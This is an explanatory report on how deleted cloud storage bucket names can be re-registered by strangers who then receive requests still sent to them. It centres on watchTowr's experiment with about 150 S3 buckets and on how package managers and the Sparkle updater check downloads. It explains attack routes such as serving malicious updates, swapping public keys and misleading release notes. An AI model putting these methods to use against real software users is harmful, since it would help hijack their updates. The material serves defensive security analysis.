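# Re-registering deleted cloud storage buckets that software still fetches from

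## How bucket names work and what happens when a bucket is deleted

A bucket is a named container for files in a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Software publishers use buckets to distribute installers, updates and scripts, and each file's address includes the bucket's name. When the owner deletes a bucket, the name usually becomes available, and another customer of the same provider can re-register it by creating a new bucket with that name. Programs and documents that still contain the old address then fetch files from the new owner's bucket, even though the new owner may have no connection to the old one.

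*8 Million Requests Later*, by the security company watchTowr, describes a small case with the names changed. A researcher clicked a link on an antivirus vendor's website to read a PDF report about a hacking group. The browser requested `files/apt-1337.pdf` from a bucket called `nationalcert-content`, and S3 returned an error because the bucket no longer existed. Anyone with an Amazon account could then have created a bucket with that name and stored their own PDF under the same path, and the vendor's link would have opened it. watchTowr rated this case as no worse than a hijacked dead link, but it later re-registered about 150 other deleted buckets, and some of the requests to those buckets were for software updates.

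### What a bucket address contains

A file's object key is the path and file name under which it is stored in a bucket. In the example, the key is `files/apt-1337.pdf`. A full address consists of the provider's host name, the bucket name and the key. On S3, the bucket name can be either the first part of the path after the host name or a subdomain in front of it. Neither form includes the account that owns the bucket.

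The address doesn't need to identify the bucket's owner because no two buckets share a name. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which runs S3, puts buckets by default in a global namespace. This is a pool of names shared by all its customers, and each name can have only one holder at a time. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* defines "global" as all accounts and regions within one partition, and lists four partitions: the standard regions, China, the US government cloud and the European sovereign cloud. Google Cloud has a single namespace for all users of Cloud Storage.

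Microsoft's Azure has one more layer. A customer creates a storage account, then containers inside it, and then files, which Azure calls blobs. Microsoft's *Naming and Referencing Containers, Blobs, and Metadata* gives the addresses in that order. Only the storage account name has to be unique across Azure, and it appears in every file's URL, as Microsoft's *Storage account overview* explains. The storage account name is therefore the Azure counterpart of a bucket name for re-registration.

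A bucket name has only one holder at a time, but like a telephone number, it can pass to someone else, so it doesn't permanently identify its owner. A plain download uses only the bucket name and the key, and it succeeds if a file comes back. AWS tells developers not to rely on naming conventions for security checks, but a script that fetches an installer from a fixed address relies on the name whether or not its author considered this.

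### The life of a name

A free bucket name goes to the first customer who creates a bucket with it. As long as that bucket exists, S3 returns the error `BucketAlreadyExists` to anyone else who tries to create one with the same name. Neither S3 nor Google Cloud lets the owner rename a bucket, so a project that wants a different name has to create a second bucket, move the files and retire the first. Even a well-run project can therefore end up with an old name to dispose of.

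While the bucket is in use, people copy its address. The owner controls some of these copies. AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* lists what to update when a bucket moves: infrastructure templates, permission policies, environment variables, settings for build pipelines and training jobs, application configuration, and secrets. Other copies are in strangers' install scripts, repository forks, and tutorials, which the owner can't edit and often doesn't know about.

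S3 lets an owner delete a bucket only once it is empty. After deletion, the bucket's name becomes available again. Any link, script or setting that still contains the address is now a stale reference, meaning that it points to a bucket its author no longer controls. AWS warns in its *General purpose bucket naming rules* that another account can take the name and "can therefore potentially receive requests intended for the deleted bucket".

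After a bucket is deleted, requests to it fail with `NoSuchBucket` for a period that can last years. A person who clicks a link sees the error immediately, but a program may only log it and try again the next night, and nobody may read the log. During this period, the stale reference does little harm beyond a broken download.

Re-registering a deleted bucket doesn't require special skill, a stolen password or a flaw in the storage service. watchTowr entered each name in the ordinary form for creating a bucket. The new owner gets the name and any traffic still sent to it, but not the old files or settings. At first, a request for an old key still fails, but now because the file is missing rather than the bucket. The new owner can turn on logging, as watchTowr did, to record the key in each request and the network address it came from.

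Once the new owner stores a file under a requested key, requests for that file succeed. A program fetching it from the expected address cannot distinguish this from the original server being repaired after an outage, unless it checks the file itself or who owns the bucket.

### What encryption and signatures prove

Most bucket addresses use HTTPS, but HTTPS does not detect a change of bucket owner. When the connection opens, the server presents a certificate, and the client checks that it covers the host name in the address. That host belongs to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the certificate proves that the client has reached the provider but does not identify which customer holds the bucket.

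On S3, a re-registered bucket has a valid certificate immediately, without the new owner applying for one. If the bucket name is in the path, it isn't part of the host name that the client checks. If the name is a subdomain, Amazon's wildcard certificate covers it. A wildcard stands for only one label between two dots, so the certificate doesn't work for bucket names containing periods, which AWS advises avoiding. Encryption stops an outsider from altering a file in transit, but it doesn't protect a client that fetches the file from a stranger's bucket.

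A download from a public bucket is usually anonymous, meaning the request names a bucket and an object key but doesn't identify the caller. Programs inside companies more often sign their requests. The program uses a secret key to compute a signature over the request, and the provider verifies the signature to establish which account is calling. Signing a request doesn't let the caller verify who owns the bucket, and S3's normal response contains no signature from the owner that the caller could check.

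Permission checks on signed requests don't stop a program from fetching from a bucket that someone else has re-registered. AWS policies identify a bucket by a resource name, `arn:aws:s3:::bucket-name`, that leaves the region and account number fields empty. A policy that lets a program read from a bucket therefore still applies after someone else registers the bucket's name. When the caller and the bucket belong to different accounts, the caller's policy and the bucket's policy must both allow the request. The victim's old policy already allows it, and the new owner can allow it by opening the new bucket to everyone. Google Cloud also lets a bucket's owner decide which outsiders can access it, so whoever re-registers the name can grant access to the victim's software.

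Experiments suggest that authorised traffic goes to whichever bucket currently has the name. *The Global Namespace Risk*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of S3 replication, a feature that copies each new file from one bucket to another. The researchers set up replication between two buckets in the same account, deleted the destination bucket, created one with the same name in an outside account, and uploaded a file to the source. The copy arrived in the outside account. Amazon Data Firehose, which delivers streams of data to storage, behaved the same way, as did three Google Cloud services, including the one that exports an organisation's logs. In Google Cloud, the export settings still looked valid after the switch. Because these services send data to the bucket, a stale reference can leak files as well as fetch bad ones.

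The tests are limited because Unit 42's simulated attacker already had permission to delete the victim's bucket, which is far more access than a stranger has. The researchers describe the case in which the owner deletes the bucket and forgets the data stream, but they didn't demonstrate it. They had found no real attacker using the technique, and Google has since changed how the affected services interact with their target buckets. The tests do show that, on both clouds, several of the provider's own services identified the destination by name alone.

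S3 offers an optional ownership check. A caller can state which account it expects to own the bucket, and S3 refuses the request if a different account owns it. AWS recommends this because S3 "identifies buckets based on their names". The check only happens if the request specifies the expected owner, so an old script written without it stays unprotected unless someone updates the script.

### How soon a name comes free

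AWS says that some time might pass before a deleted bucket's name is available again, and that another account may take it before the old owner can. AWS doesn't commit to a particular delay, and its naming rules give the old owner no priority. The rules also don't cover what happens to names when a customer closes a whole account, so it is safest to assume that the names become free once AWS has deleted the buckets. AWS advises customers who worry about reuse to empty the bucket and keep it. Since March 2026, customers can also choose an account regional namespace, in which a deleted name stays reserved for the account that used it.

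Google releases deleted names faster and is more precise about the timing. A deleted name typically becomes available within seconds, according to Google Cloud, although requests to a new bucket in a different location may fail for about the first ten minutes. Google also has soft deletion, which keeps a deleted bucket and its contents recoverable for 7 days by default. The owner can extend this to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's soft-delete page.

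Soft deletion doesn't reserve the bucket's name. According to Google Cloud's *Use soft-deleted buckets*, anyone can create a bucket with the same name during the retention period, and the old owner then can't restore the old bucket until the new one is gone. A stranger who re-registers the name in the first week therefore gets the old bucket's traffic, and the owner has to persuade either the stranger or Google to remove the new bucket before the retention period ends.

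When a customer deletes a whole Google Cloud project, the unit that contains the buckets, the bucket names may stay unavailable for weeks or longer, which can exceed the wait after deleting a single bucket. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage release notes* describe a change to how deleted projects' data is handled from August 17, 2026. If a bucket has soft deletion enabled, Google now keeps it for the soft-delete period or the project's recovery window, whichever is shorter. Buckets without soft deletion may disappear immediately. The 2026 change concerns recovery, and Google doesn't present it as a promise to keep names reserved.

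Azure is stricter about who can reuse a deleted name, though Microsoft's descriptions of the rule don't quite agree. Microsoft's guidance on storage account name errors says that, for security reasons, it denies a request for a recently deleted name if the request comes from a different subscription and a different tenant. (A tenant is one organisation's directory of users, and can have several subscriptions.) Microsoft's *Recover a deleted storage account* says the old owner has 14 days to recover the account, without a guarantee, and only if nobody has since created a new account with the same name. That condition suggests that someone can reuse the name within the 14 days.

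Sources disagree about who has to wait before reusing the name of a deleted Azure storage account. In *help getting storage account created/restored* (2026), a post on Microsoft's forum, Kawamura had been trying for more than 15 days to reuse the name of an account he had deleted himself, but Azure still reported it as taken. A moderator replied that the name stays reserved against everyone for 14 days and then becomes available to any Azure customer. Wilson's developer note, *Azure Storage Account*, also gives 14 days but says only other tenants have to wait, while the old tenant can reuse the name at once. Unit 42's tests fit Wilson's version better. The researchers could promptly recreate a deleted account in another subscription of the same tenant if soft deletion was off, while Azure blocked other tenants for several days. Wilson is probably right about who has to wait, but it remains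 unclear why Kawamura's name was still unavailable.

These delays before a name can be reused matter most when a deleted bucket has live traffic and an attacker is waiting to claim it. For an address that has been in a tutorial since 2019, it makes little difference whether the name became available after ten seconds or two weeks. Between January and April 2024, for example, Surana and Gamazo Sanchez, in *It’s By Design*, found more than 8,000 references to Azure resources that no longer existed and that any customer could have created. The references were in Microsoft's own code repositories, container images and packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. They covered several kinds of Azure resource, including storage accounts.

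The two researchers, who work for the security company Trend Micro, also claimed a free storage account called `accountname`, a placeholder that appears in many tutorials. In four weeks it received about 54,000 requests from 2,176 network addresses. Much of this traffic came from scanners guessing container names and looking for credentials, so the total is a poor measure of how many real systems depended on the name. More than 1,000 of the requests are harder to dismiss, because they came from addresses in Microsoft's own network, tried to fetch Word documents and carried an access token for the account. A new storage account has new keys, so Azure should reject a token made with the old ones, but the callers had still sent their tokens to a stranger's account. Surana and Gamazo Sanchez couldn't tell who was behind the requests, and they chose not to offer a document to find out. Microsoft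 took over the resources they had reported and barred customers from creating them again.

### Squatting and takeover of web addresses

Re-registration is closely related to bucket squatting, which means registering a predictable bucket name before the customer expected to use it does. Usage varies, and *How to combat bucket squatting in five steps* (Amir and Mulugeta, 2025), written for Google Cloud's security office, uses "bucket squatting" for both. The two are worth distinguishing because they have different causes and a defence against one can be useless against the other.

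A squatter predicts a bucket's name and creates it before the intended owner does. If a tool names its buckets by a fixed pattern, such as a product name followed by a region, someone who knows the pattern can create the bucket for a region the customer hasn't used yet and wait for the tool to start storing files there. A random string in the name prevents this, and AWS recommends one. It doesn't prevent re-registration, because the stale reference contains the full name, including the random string. Google Cloud lists hard-to-guess names among its precautions against reuse of deleted names, but they help only if the old name never appeared anywhere an outsider could read it. Google's other two suggestions, removing old references and keeping the empty bucket, address the actual cause.

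The third case involves the domain name system (DNS), which directs a domain name to a server. A company can make an address under its own domain an alias for a cloud resource. Microsoft explains that if the company deletes the resource but leaves the alias, the alias points to nothing until someone else creates a resource with the old name. Visitors to the company's address then get the stranger's content. Security people call this subdomain takeover. watchTowr describes an S3 version, in which a blog's domain points to a deleted bucket with the same name as the domain, and a stranger re-registers the bucket. Google makes this harder because a customer who wants a bucket name with dots in it, such as a domain name, must first prove ownership of the domain.

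Subdomain takeover of this kind also involves a re-registration, but it does more damage to a visitor's trust because the address in the browser belongs to the company. The new holder may be able to collect login cookies that the company's other sites share with the subdomain. A certificate doesn't protect visitors either, because according to Microsoft, whoever controls the hijacked subdomain can apply for a valid one. Deleting the alias ends a subdomain takeover for every visitor at once, since they all depend on that one record, but when a provider's address is written directly into a script, there is no alias to delete and someone has to correct each copy.

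## The watchTowr experiment with about 150 deleted buckets

In November 2024, watchTowr set out to learn how many programs still request files from S3 buckets that their owners have deleted. It re-registered about 150 such buckets and logged more than 8 million requests in two months, some of them from government, military and bank networks. The researchers published the results on 4 February 2025. They served no harmful files, so the study shows what programs requested but not how many would have run a file from a bucket's new owner.

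watchTowr had run similar tests on other abandoned infrastructure. According to SecurityWeek's *Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets Could Have Enabled Attacks Against Governments, Big Firms*, watchTowr's researchers had gained administrator powers over the .mobi domain for $20 by acquiring an old WHOIS server, which is used to look up who holds a domain. They had also taken over more than 4,000 back doors in hacked systems by registering the expired domain names that the back doors still contacted. They chose S3 for the new study because it was the first storage service they thought of. They expect the same result from any provider but tested only S3, and Azure's limits on who can reuse a deleted name might change the result there.

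### How the researchers chose and watched the buckets

The researchers wanted files that many people use, so they looked for buckets that had probably belonged to governments, Fortune 500 companies, technology companies, security companies or major open-source projects. They started with six kinds of asset: container applications (programs packaged with everything they need to run), automated build systems, source code repositories, mobile apps, documentation and deployment instructions. They found other kinds of file once the logs began to fill.

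watchTowr's researchers adapted part of the company's commercial scanning product to find stale references and ran it for two months. When it found an available bucket name that looked interesting, they registered the name and started logging requests. Buckets registered later therefore had less time to collect requests. CyberScoop's *Here’s all the ways an abandoned cloud instance can cause security issues* reports that the whole project took four months, which must include work besides the two months of logging.

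Each log entry contained the caller's network address, the bucket and the object key. Some of the entries that watchTowr published also show the user agent, text in which a program identifies itself, often by name and version. AWS can also log the time, the type of operation (such as a download or an upload) and the caller's AWS account, or the word "anonymous" if the caller hadn't signed the request. These fields appear in a full log record from a smaller test in 2026, which the pseudonymous researcher Humpty/Tony published in *does-not-exist-bucket exists now and it's mine*.

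watchTowr describes malicious updates and templates only as things it could have served. In The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, Benjamin Harris, the company's chief executive, compares the buckets to a newly bought house that keeps getting letters for its previous owners. He says the company neither read the letters nor answered them. The logs correspond to the envelopes, which were enough to suggest who had written and what they wanted.

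The experiment cost only $420.85. Lyons, in The Register, describes this as the price of re-registering the buckets, but watchTowr explains that it covered storage, logging and the many searches the researchers ran on their logs. Registration was probably the smallest part, since an empty bucket costs nothing, as Humpty/Tony points out. An attacker who didn't care about keeping records could have held the bucket names for less.

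### What arrived

Programs and people sent the buckets requests for software updates, ready-to-run programs for Windows, Linux and macOS, JavaScript files for websites, and virtual machine images. They also requested CloudFormation templates, which AWS uses to build servers and set permissions in a customer's account, and configurations for SSL VPN appliances, which employees use to connect to a company's internal network from outside.

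watchTowr traced the callers' addresses through DNS and WHOIS records. It found government networks in the United States, the United Kingdom, Poland, Australia, South Korea, Turkey, Taiwan and Chile, among others. The US addresses included NASA, several laboratories and state governments. Military networks, Fortune 500 companies, banks, universities, casinos and security companies also appeared. The researchers declined to publish which networks had contacted which bucket, because they didn't want to make a target of any project or vendor.

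They made a few exceptions without naming the organisation. One concerned BOSH, a tool for managing virtual machines. DNS records suggested that some of the computers requesting a BOSH program were production servers of a major payment card network. The evidence in a second case is stronger because it doesn't depend on network addresses. Some requests for an SSL VPN vendor's templates came from AWS accounts with usernames at the vendor's email domain. The vendor's employees were apparently trying to deploy its product from a bucket it no longer controlled.

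Spread evenly, 8 million requests come to about 53,000 per bucket, or about 130,000 a day for the whole set. The cost comes to $2.81 per bucket. The average cost is a fair guide to how cheap the experiment was, but the average number of requests says little about a typical bucket. watchTowr published figures for only a few of the files, and those figures differ greatly:

| What callers requested | Published count | Unit |
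|---|---|---|
| `.pom` files, which list the components a software build needs | more than 1 million | requests |
| The echo-chamber-js script, which site owners embed in web pages | about 2,000 | requests |
| Update list for GitUp, a Mac program for managing source code | tens of thousands | source addresses |
| Files for the Houseparty Mac app | almost 3,000 | source addresses |

The typical bucket probably received far fewer requests than the average of 53,000, because a few very busy buckets raise that average. Requests for `.pom` files made up at least an eighth of the total, and many of them went to a bucket that had once been the official source of Fabric, a crash-reporting toolkit whose users had since been told to move to another product. The echo-chamber-js script drew about 33 requests a day, so if its bucket received little else, it had less than 4% of the average traffic. watchTowr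 didn't publish a median or a count for each bucket.

A few machines can also make many requests. watchTowr attributes the million `.pom` requests to "hundreds" of build servers, which implies an average of at least a thousand requests from each. This is plausible, since one build may need many components and a busy server runs many builds. An updater that checks once an hour makes about 1,460 requests in two months, so 36 such machines could produce the average bucket's traffic.

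A large request count does not show how many installations sent the requests. Willison (2024), in *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, describes how Maciej Pocwierz created a bucket in 2024 whose name happened to be a placeholder in widely used software. In a single day, it received 100 million attempts to upload files, about twelve times the number of requests watchTowr's 150 buckets received in two months. AWS charged $5 per million requests at the time, even for uploads it rejected, though it refunded Pocwierz's bill. Many copies of the software must have had the same default setting, but the number of copies cannot be determined from the traffic.

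### Why old addresses survive

One SSL VPN vendor still had a PDF manual online with instructions for customers to download an archive from a deleted bucket, unpack it and give the contents to AWS. The vendor's GitHub pages also had buttons that launched a deployment from a template in another deleted bucket. A deployment script in a second vendor's archived GitHub project still contained the old address. An unmaintained project can still be usable, and the logs recorded repeated requests for that vendor's template.

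*7-Technologies Termis DLL Hijacking (Update A)* (2012) is a security advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a flaw in Danish software for managing district energy networks. In it, CISA told users to install a patch and linked to the file in an S3 bucket. The bucket later disappeared, but the link stayed in the advisory for more than a decade. By the time of the study, anyone could have registered the bucket's name and offered a different file under a government agency's recommendation. CISA removed the link after watchTowr reported the problem, though the archived advisory still mentions the patch.

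Some references may have been wrong from the start. Documentation for an add-on to the code editor VSCode told users to fetch an installer from `airgap.svc.anaconda.com.s3.amazonaws.com`. Anaconda is a software distribution popular in data science, and its actual download site had the same address without the Amazon ending. watchTowr suspects a typo that other websites then copied, but it couldn't rule out that Anaconda had once owned the bucket. That is plausible too, because an S3 bucket that serves a website under its own domain is normally named after that domain. If it was a typo, there had been no earlier bucket to delete, but users who followed the instructions faced the same risk.

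Other requests apparently came from machines running unattended. An antivirus vendor had moved the updates for its Linux program to a new location, but computers with the earlier settings still contacted the old bucket. New SSL VPN appliances, apparently started automatically to handle extra load, requested their basic configuration from another deleted bucket. The researchers couldn't find the source of that address in several versions of the appliance's software, and the vendor didn't explain it when they asked.

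An owner who loses a bucket this way may also lose the means to repair the mistake. Schneier (2025), in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, points out that developers normally fix installed software by sending an update, but someone else now controls the update channel. Developers often can't identify the affected installations either, because those installations now send their requests to the new owner. A vendor can correct its website, but it can't redirect an old program that checks only the deleted bucket.

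### How long the requests continue

Houseparty was a social app that closed in 2021. Its Mac version used Sparkle, a common toolkit that lets an application check for updates by fetching a small file called `appcast.xml`. More than three years after the service closed, watchTowr's bucket still received requests from almost 3,000 source addresses, evidently because copies of the app were still running on people's computers. Installed copies keep checking for updates until someone removes them, but the company behind a closed service has little reason to keep paying attention to the bucket they check.

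Popular software, not just abandoned projects, can keep pointing to a deleted bucket. GitUp has about 11,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, and its update file received requests from tens of thousands of IP addresses. Homebrew, which many Mac users rely on to install programs, had also been set at some point to download GitUp from the deleted bucket.

The oldest dated case is a bucket called `mozilla-games`. It had held installers for Emscripten, a compiler that turns programs into a form web browsers can run. watchTowr could see from the documentation's history on GitHub that Emscripten's developers had removed the bucket's address in March 2015. More than nine years later, the bucket received a request for an old Windows installer. The address also appeared in the source code of Android's development tools.

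watchTowr suggests that attackers may have had nine years to register `mozilla-games`, but the evidence supports only part of that. The change in 2015 shows when the documentation stopped recommending the bucket. The owner may have kept it for years afterwards, and nobody else could have taken the name during that time. Only Amazon knows when it became free. Nine years is a good measure of how long requests can continue after a project has moved on, and an upper limit on how long this particular name was available.

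### What the requests prove

The title of watchTowr's article compares the experiment with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia put a back door into updates for widely used network software. Schneier agrees and considers the bucket version "much more extensive". The comparison is fair in terms of access, since watchTowr reached many products for about $400 without breaking into any of them. But the SolarWinds attackers delivered working malware, while watchTowr counted requests for missing files. Some of the 8 million requests came from programs that check signatures and would have rejected a replacement file, so the total doesn't show how many computers an attacker would have controlled.

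Some requests also came from automated scanners that would not have run anything they downloaded. Earlier experiments help estimate how many. In *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues (2023) monitored 112 decoy S3 buckets for six months in 2022. Most visitors only checked whether a bucket existed. The busiest decoy, whose name suggested it belonged to the carmaker Tesla, received 2,538 operations. At that rate, all 150 of watchTowr's buckets together would have received about 127,000 scanner requests over two months, less than 2% of what watchTowr recorded. The decoys described in *Stratosphere* (2023), a study of exposed storage on several clouds, received only 563 requests between October 2020 and January 2021.

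These decoys probably understate the background traffic to a bucket with an old, widely published name. A scanner has to guess a decoy's name, but a crawler can follow an old link to a deleted bucket and request the correct object key. The Azure placeholder account that Surana and Gamazo Sanchez registered received about as many requests in four weeks as watchTowr's average bucket did in two months, and much of that traffic came from scanners. Background scanning is still unlikely to explain most of the 8 million requests, because so many came from build tools and updaters requesting specific files. But it could explain a large share of the traffic to a bucket that received few requests, and a single request for a 2015 installer may well have come from a crawler.

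Two of the published log entries are less clear than watchTowr suggests. One is a request for a virtual machine image, which watchTowr attributes to someone building a machine with Vagrant, a tool for that purpose. The entry's user agent is "Vagrant Cloud box verifier", which sounds more like an automatic test of whether images in a catalogue are still available. The other is a request for Houseparty's installer, which watchTowr attributes to an ordinary person with a web browser. The user agent was Chrome on Windows, though the file was a Mac installer. A person may have wanted the Mac version for another computer, but crawlers often use the user agents of ordinary browsers, and any client can set its user agent to any text.

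Source addresses don't reliably show how many callers there were or who they were. Many internet providers periodically change their customers' addresses, so one laptop may appear under several addresses in two months, while a whole office may share a single address. The 3,000 Houseparty addresses could therefore represent fewer or more than 3,000 computers. An address in a government range shows that the request left through a government network, but the device might be a server with access to sensitive data, an employee's own laptop or a scanner run by the security team. watchTowr acknowledges that it usually couldn't confirm who was making the requests.

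The way the researchers chose buckets limits what can be learned from the study about deleted buckets in general. They couldn't see a bucket's traffic before they registered it, so they didn't choose buckets for being busy. But they did choose well-known owners and names that looked interesting, which would tend to produce more requests and more important callers than a random sample. They also didn't publish how many free names they passed over, so readers can't estimate how many dangerous buckets exist or what proportion of deleted buckets still receive requests for software.

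watchTowr also has something to sell. Its commercial product finds exposed systems, the research tool was an adapted part of it, and the article ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. This is a reason to be careful with the dramatic comparisons and the choice of examples, less so with the basic finding. AWS accepted that customers had deleted buckets to which other people's applications still referred, and CISA corrected its page. Neither of them confirmed the figure of 8 million, which rests on logs that watchTowr hasn't published.

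### What happened to the buckets afterwards

When the experiment ended, watchTowr didn't want to maintain about 150 buckets forever, but if it deleted them after naming them in an article, anyone could register them again. AWS agreed to sinkhole almost all of them, which means it holds the names so that nobody can use them to serve files. In a statement in TechTarget's *WatchTowr warns abandoned S3 buckets pose supply chain risk*, AWS confirmed that it had blocked these specific buckets from being created again and complained that watchTowr did the research without notifying it first. The two companies disagree about whether Amazon should allow any deleted name to be reused.

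watchTowr returned a few buckets to their original owners, but only where it already knew the vendor's security team from earlier work and could verify who was receiving the bucket. Returning the others would have been risky, because the person who answers an email at a company with 20,000 employees may be in the wrong department or may want to misuse the bucket. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped introduce watchTowr to the right teams.

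The sinkhole removed the danger from those names but did not fix the software that uses them. An old copy of Houseparty can still request an update, and the request fails, as it did before the experiment. AWS's block covers only the buckets that watchTowr reported, so it does not protect other deleted names with similar traffic.

### Later tests

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. A repeat would need a new set of deleted buckets, since AWS has blocked the original names. It would be more informative if researchers picked the buckets at random from all the available names they found, and published the number of requests and distinct clients for each one.

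Humpty/Tony's test, from around March 2026, used a similar method on a different kind of name. The researcher registered placeholders such as `does-not-exist-bucket`, which developers use to test how a program handles a missing bucket. Such a test should simulate the storage service, but if the developer forgets to set up the simulation, the program contacts the real service. Humpty/Tony soon saw software tests calling the buckets, and some of the tests uploaded files. Humpty/Tony gives no totals and withholds most details for fear of being sued, so the account supports the general idea that programs will trust a bucket because of its name, but it can't be used to check watchTowr's numbers.

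The closest large test in 2026 involved servers instead of buckets. *Researchers Hijack Five US Treasury Subdomains for Just $3 Each* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that security researchers took over five US Treasury subdomains through abandoned cloud infrastructure. *Researchers Took Over Five US Treasury Subdomains for $3 Each* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the Treasury's DNS records still pointed to the IP addresses of AWS servers it had switched off. Researchers at the security company Intruder obtained those IP addresses from AWS and could then serve their own content under a genuine .gov name. A 48-hour sweep produced 28 takeovers in all. This method is less direct than re-registering a bucket, because the attacker has to get a particular IP address from Amazon's pool and can't choose it by name. The Treasury subdomains have since been fixed, and Intruder says it accessed no government data.

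## Which downloads a new bucket owner could replace

A program that downloads a file from a re-registered bucket usually saves it, unpacks it if it is an archive, and then installs it, runs it or reads settings from it. Some programs first apply an integrity check, which uses a hash or signature to test whether the file is the one its publisher released. If the program gets the expected hash or public key from outside the bucket, a new owner can make the download fail but can't substitute another file. If the hash or key comes from the bucket, or if there is no check, the program will use whatever file the new owner stores under the right object key.

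### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 hexadecimal digits for a file of any size, and changing a single byte produces a different value. A publisher can post the hash on its website, and anyone who downloads the file can compute its hash and compare the two.

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not who made them. Suppose a publisher keeps an installer and a text file containing the installer's hash in the same bucket, then deletes the bucket. Whoever re-registers the name can upload a different installer along with its hash, and the comparison will succeed. A hash in the same bucket can still reveal a damaged download.

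In May 2017, attackers broke into a server that distributed HandBrake, a free video converter, and replaced the Mac version with malware. According to HandBrake's *SECURITY WARNING*, the malicious file didn't match the hashes on the project's website or its GitHub pages, which weren't on the hacked server, so anyone who compared them would have noticed. WeLiveSecurity (2017), a news site run by the antivirus company ESET, doubted that many people check hashes, and the file stayed online for almost four days.

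A digital signature also ties a file to its publisher. The publisher generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. The publisher then uses the private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature can be stored in the same bucket as the file, because a new owner can't produce a valid one for a different file. The public key has to come from somewhere else, since a new owner could replace it with their own and sign malware with the matching private key. Signatures suit software updates because the user's computer needs to get the public key only once, whereas it would need a new hash for every release.

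### Linux packages

Debian and Ubuntu install software with a package manager called apt, and Red Hat's systems long used one called yum. Both install packages as root, with full administrator rights, so a malicious package could take over the computer. The antivirus vendor's deleted bucket in watchTowr's logs had apparently held packages for both.

Debian's *apt-secure* describes how apt protects every package with a single signature. The archive lists a hash of each package in files called Packages, lists the hashes of those files in a file called Release, and signs Release. apt verifies the signature with a public key already on the user's computer, then checks each Packages file and each package against the listed hashes. A new bucket owner who alters a package must also alter its hash in Packages and the hash of Packages in Release, but can't sign the altered Release.

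watchTowr therefore concluded that it couldn't have taken over the antivirus vendor's customers, and treated the deleted bucket as a sign of poor housekeeping. This is probably right for computers that already had the program. But watchTowr traces their protection back to a key on the Linux installation CD, and Debian explains that a default installation has keys only for its own repositories. The antivirus vendor's key must have arrived separately. On a new computer, an install script that fetched the key from the deleted bucket would have accepted the new owner's key instead.

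Older versions of apt were also less strict. *Attacks against GPG signed APT repositories*, by the package hosting company packagecloud, explains that Ubuntu 16.04 by default allowed unsigned package lists from a repository it had never verified. With versions of apt before 1.1, an attacker could withhold the signed list and send an unsigned one even if apt had verified the repository earlier. One logged request came from apt 1.2.32 on Ubuntu 16.04. That computer had presumably verified the repository while the vendor still ran it, so it should have reported an error if it received an unsigned list.

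packagecloud's main advice is to serve packages over an encrypted connection, but this doesn't help against a new bucket owner, whose connection has a valid certificate. Current versions of apt refuse unsigned repositories by default, although users can override this.

yum verifies a signature inside each package, but this depends on its settings. In the configuration reference for DNF, yum's successor, the default is "False" both for checking packages and for checking the package list. Distributions normally switch the package check on themselves. Fedora's *Enforcing signature checking by default* states that yum and DNF have had it on since Fedora began, but there was at least one lapse. Red Hat Bugzilla's *DNF has no default enabled gpgcheck setting* (2024) records that Fedora 41's configuration omitted the setting. If a user added a repository without specifying the check, DNF installed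 packages from it with only a warning. Fedora corrected this in December 2024.

Fedora has since added a second safeguard. RPM, the program that DNF uses to install packages, traditionally verified signatures if it found them but didn't require them. RPM 6.0 requires them by default, and Fedora's *rpm-6.0.1-5.fc45* (2026) turned on this requirement for Fedora 45 in February 2026. Administrators can still exempt a repository from it. They can also give DNF a web address for the public key, and if that address points to the deleted bucket, a new computer will fetch the new owner's key. DNF asks the user to approve a new key, but a script can approve it automatically.

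A new owner can also offer old files with genuine signatures, which remain valid after someone discovers a flaw in the files. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008), a study of ten package managers, describes this as a replay attack, in which the server supplies an outdated package with a known flaw that the attacker then exploits. At the time, yum also didn't verify the package list, so a server could falsely list a flawed package as a requirement of another one. Most package managers won't replace a newer version with an older one, so replay mainly threatens new installations. An apt repository can limit replay by putting an expiry date in its Release file.

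Cappos and colleagues also described freeze attacks, in which a server hides new versions from its clients. Deleting the bucket had already had this effect on the antivirus customers, because computers with the old settings could get no updates from it, whether or not anyone re-registered the name.

### The Mac updater Sparkle

Sparkle, the update toolkit used by GitUp and Houseparty, verifies updates but by default doesn't verify `appcast.xml`, the file that announces them. Sparkle's *Publishing an update* shows that each entry gives a version number, a link to release notes, a download address and a signature for the download. The installed app contains the developer's public key, and Sparkle's *Basic Setup* recommends keeping the private key off the web server. If the app has an Apple developer signature, Sparkle also checks that the new version comes from the same developer. A new bucket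 owner could announce an update and link to malware, but Sparkle should refuse to install it.

The new owner could still use false release notes, which appear in the app's own update window, to tell users that the automatic update isn't available and that they should download the program from a web page instead. watchTowr considers this attack practical and says attackers have already used it, citing the HandBrake incident. SC Magazine's *Panic CEO pwned, has company source code stolen* identifies the victim as Steven Frank of Panic, a Mac software company. Frank's copy of HandBrake had been prompting him to update, and he followed the instruction in the update window to download a fresh copy. He downloaded it from the hacked server and gave the program administrator rights when prompted. The attackers used credentials from his Mac to copy some of Panic's source code.

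The incident is weaker evidence than watchTowr suggests. The attackers replaced a file on one download server, and neither HandBrake's warning nor Frank's account suggests that they forged the update notice. MacRumors (2017) reports that the updater in HandBrake 1.0 and later verified signatures and would have rejected the malicious file, while versions up to 0.10.5 had no such check. False release notes could plausibly work, since an experienced developer followed an update notice to a manual download and ignored the warning signs, but the attackers didn't use them here.

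watchTowr may also have been too confident that Sparkle would reject a malicious update. The release notes for Sparkle 2.6.1 describe a flaw in all earlier versions that let an attacker replace a signed update with another file and get past Sparkle's signature check. Sparkle's developers considered most apps safe from immediate attack because the attacker would first have to compromise the update server. Someone who re-registers the bucket already controls that server.

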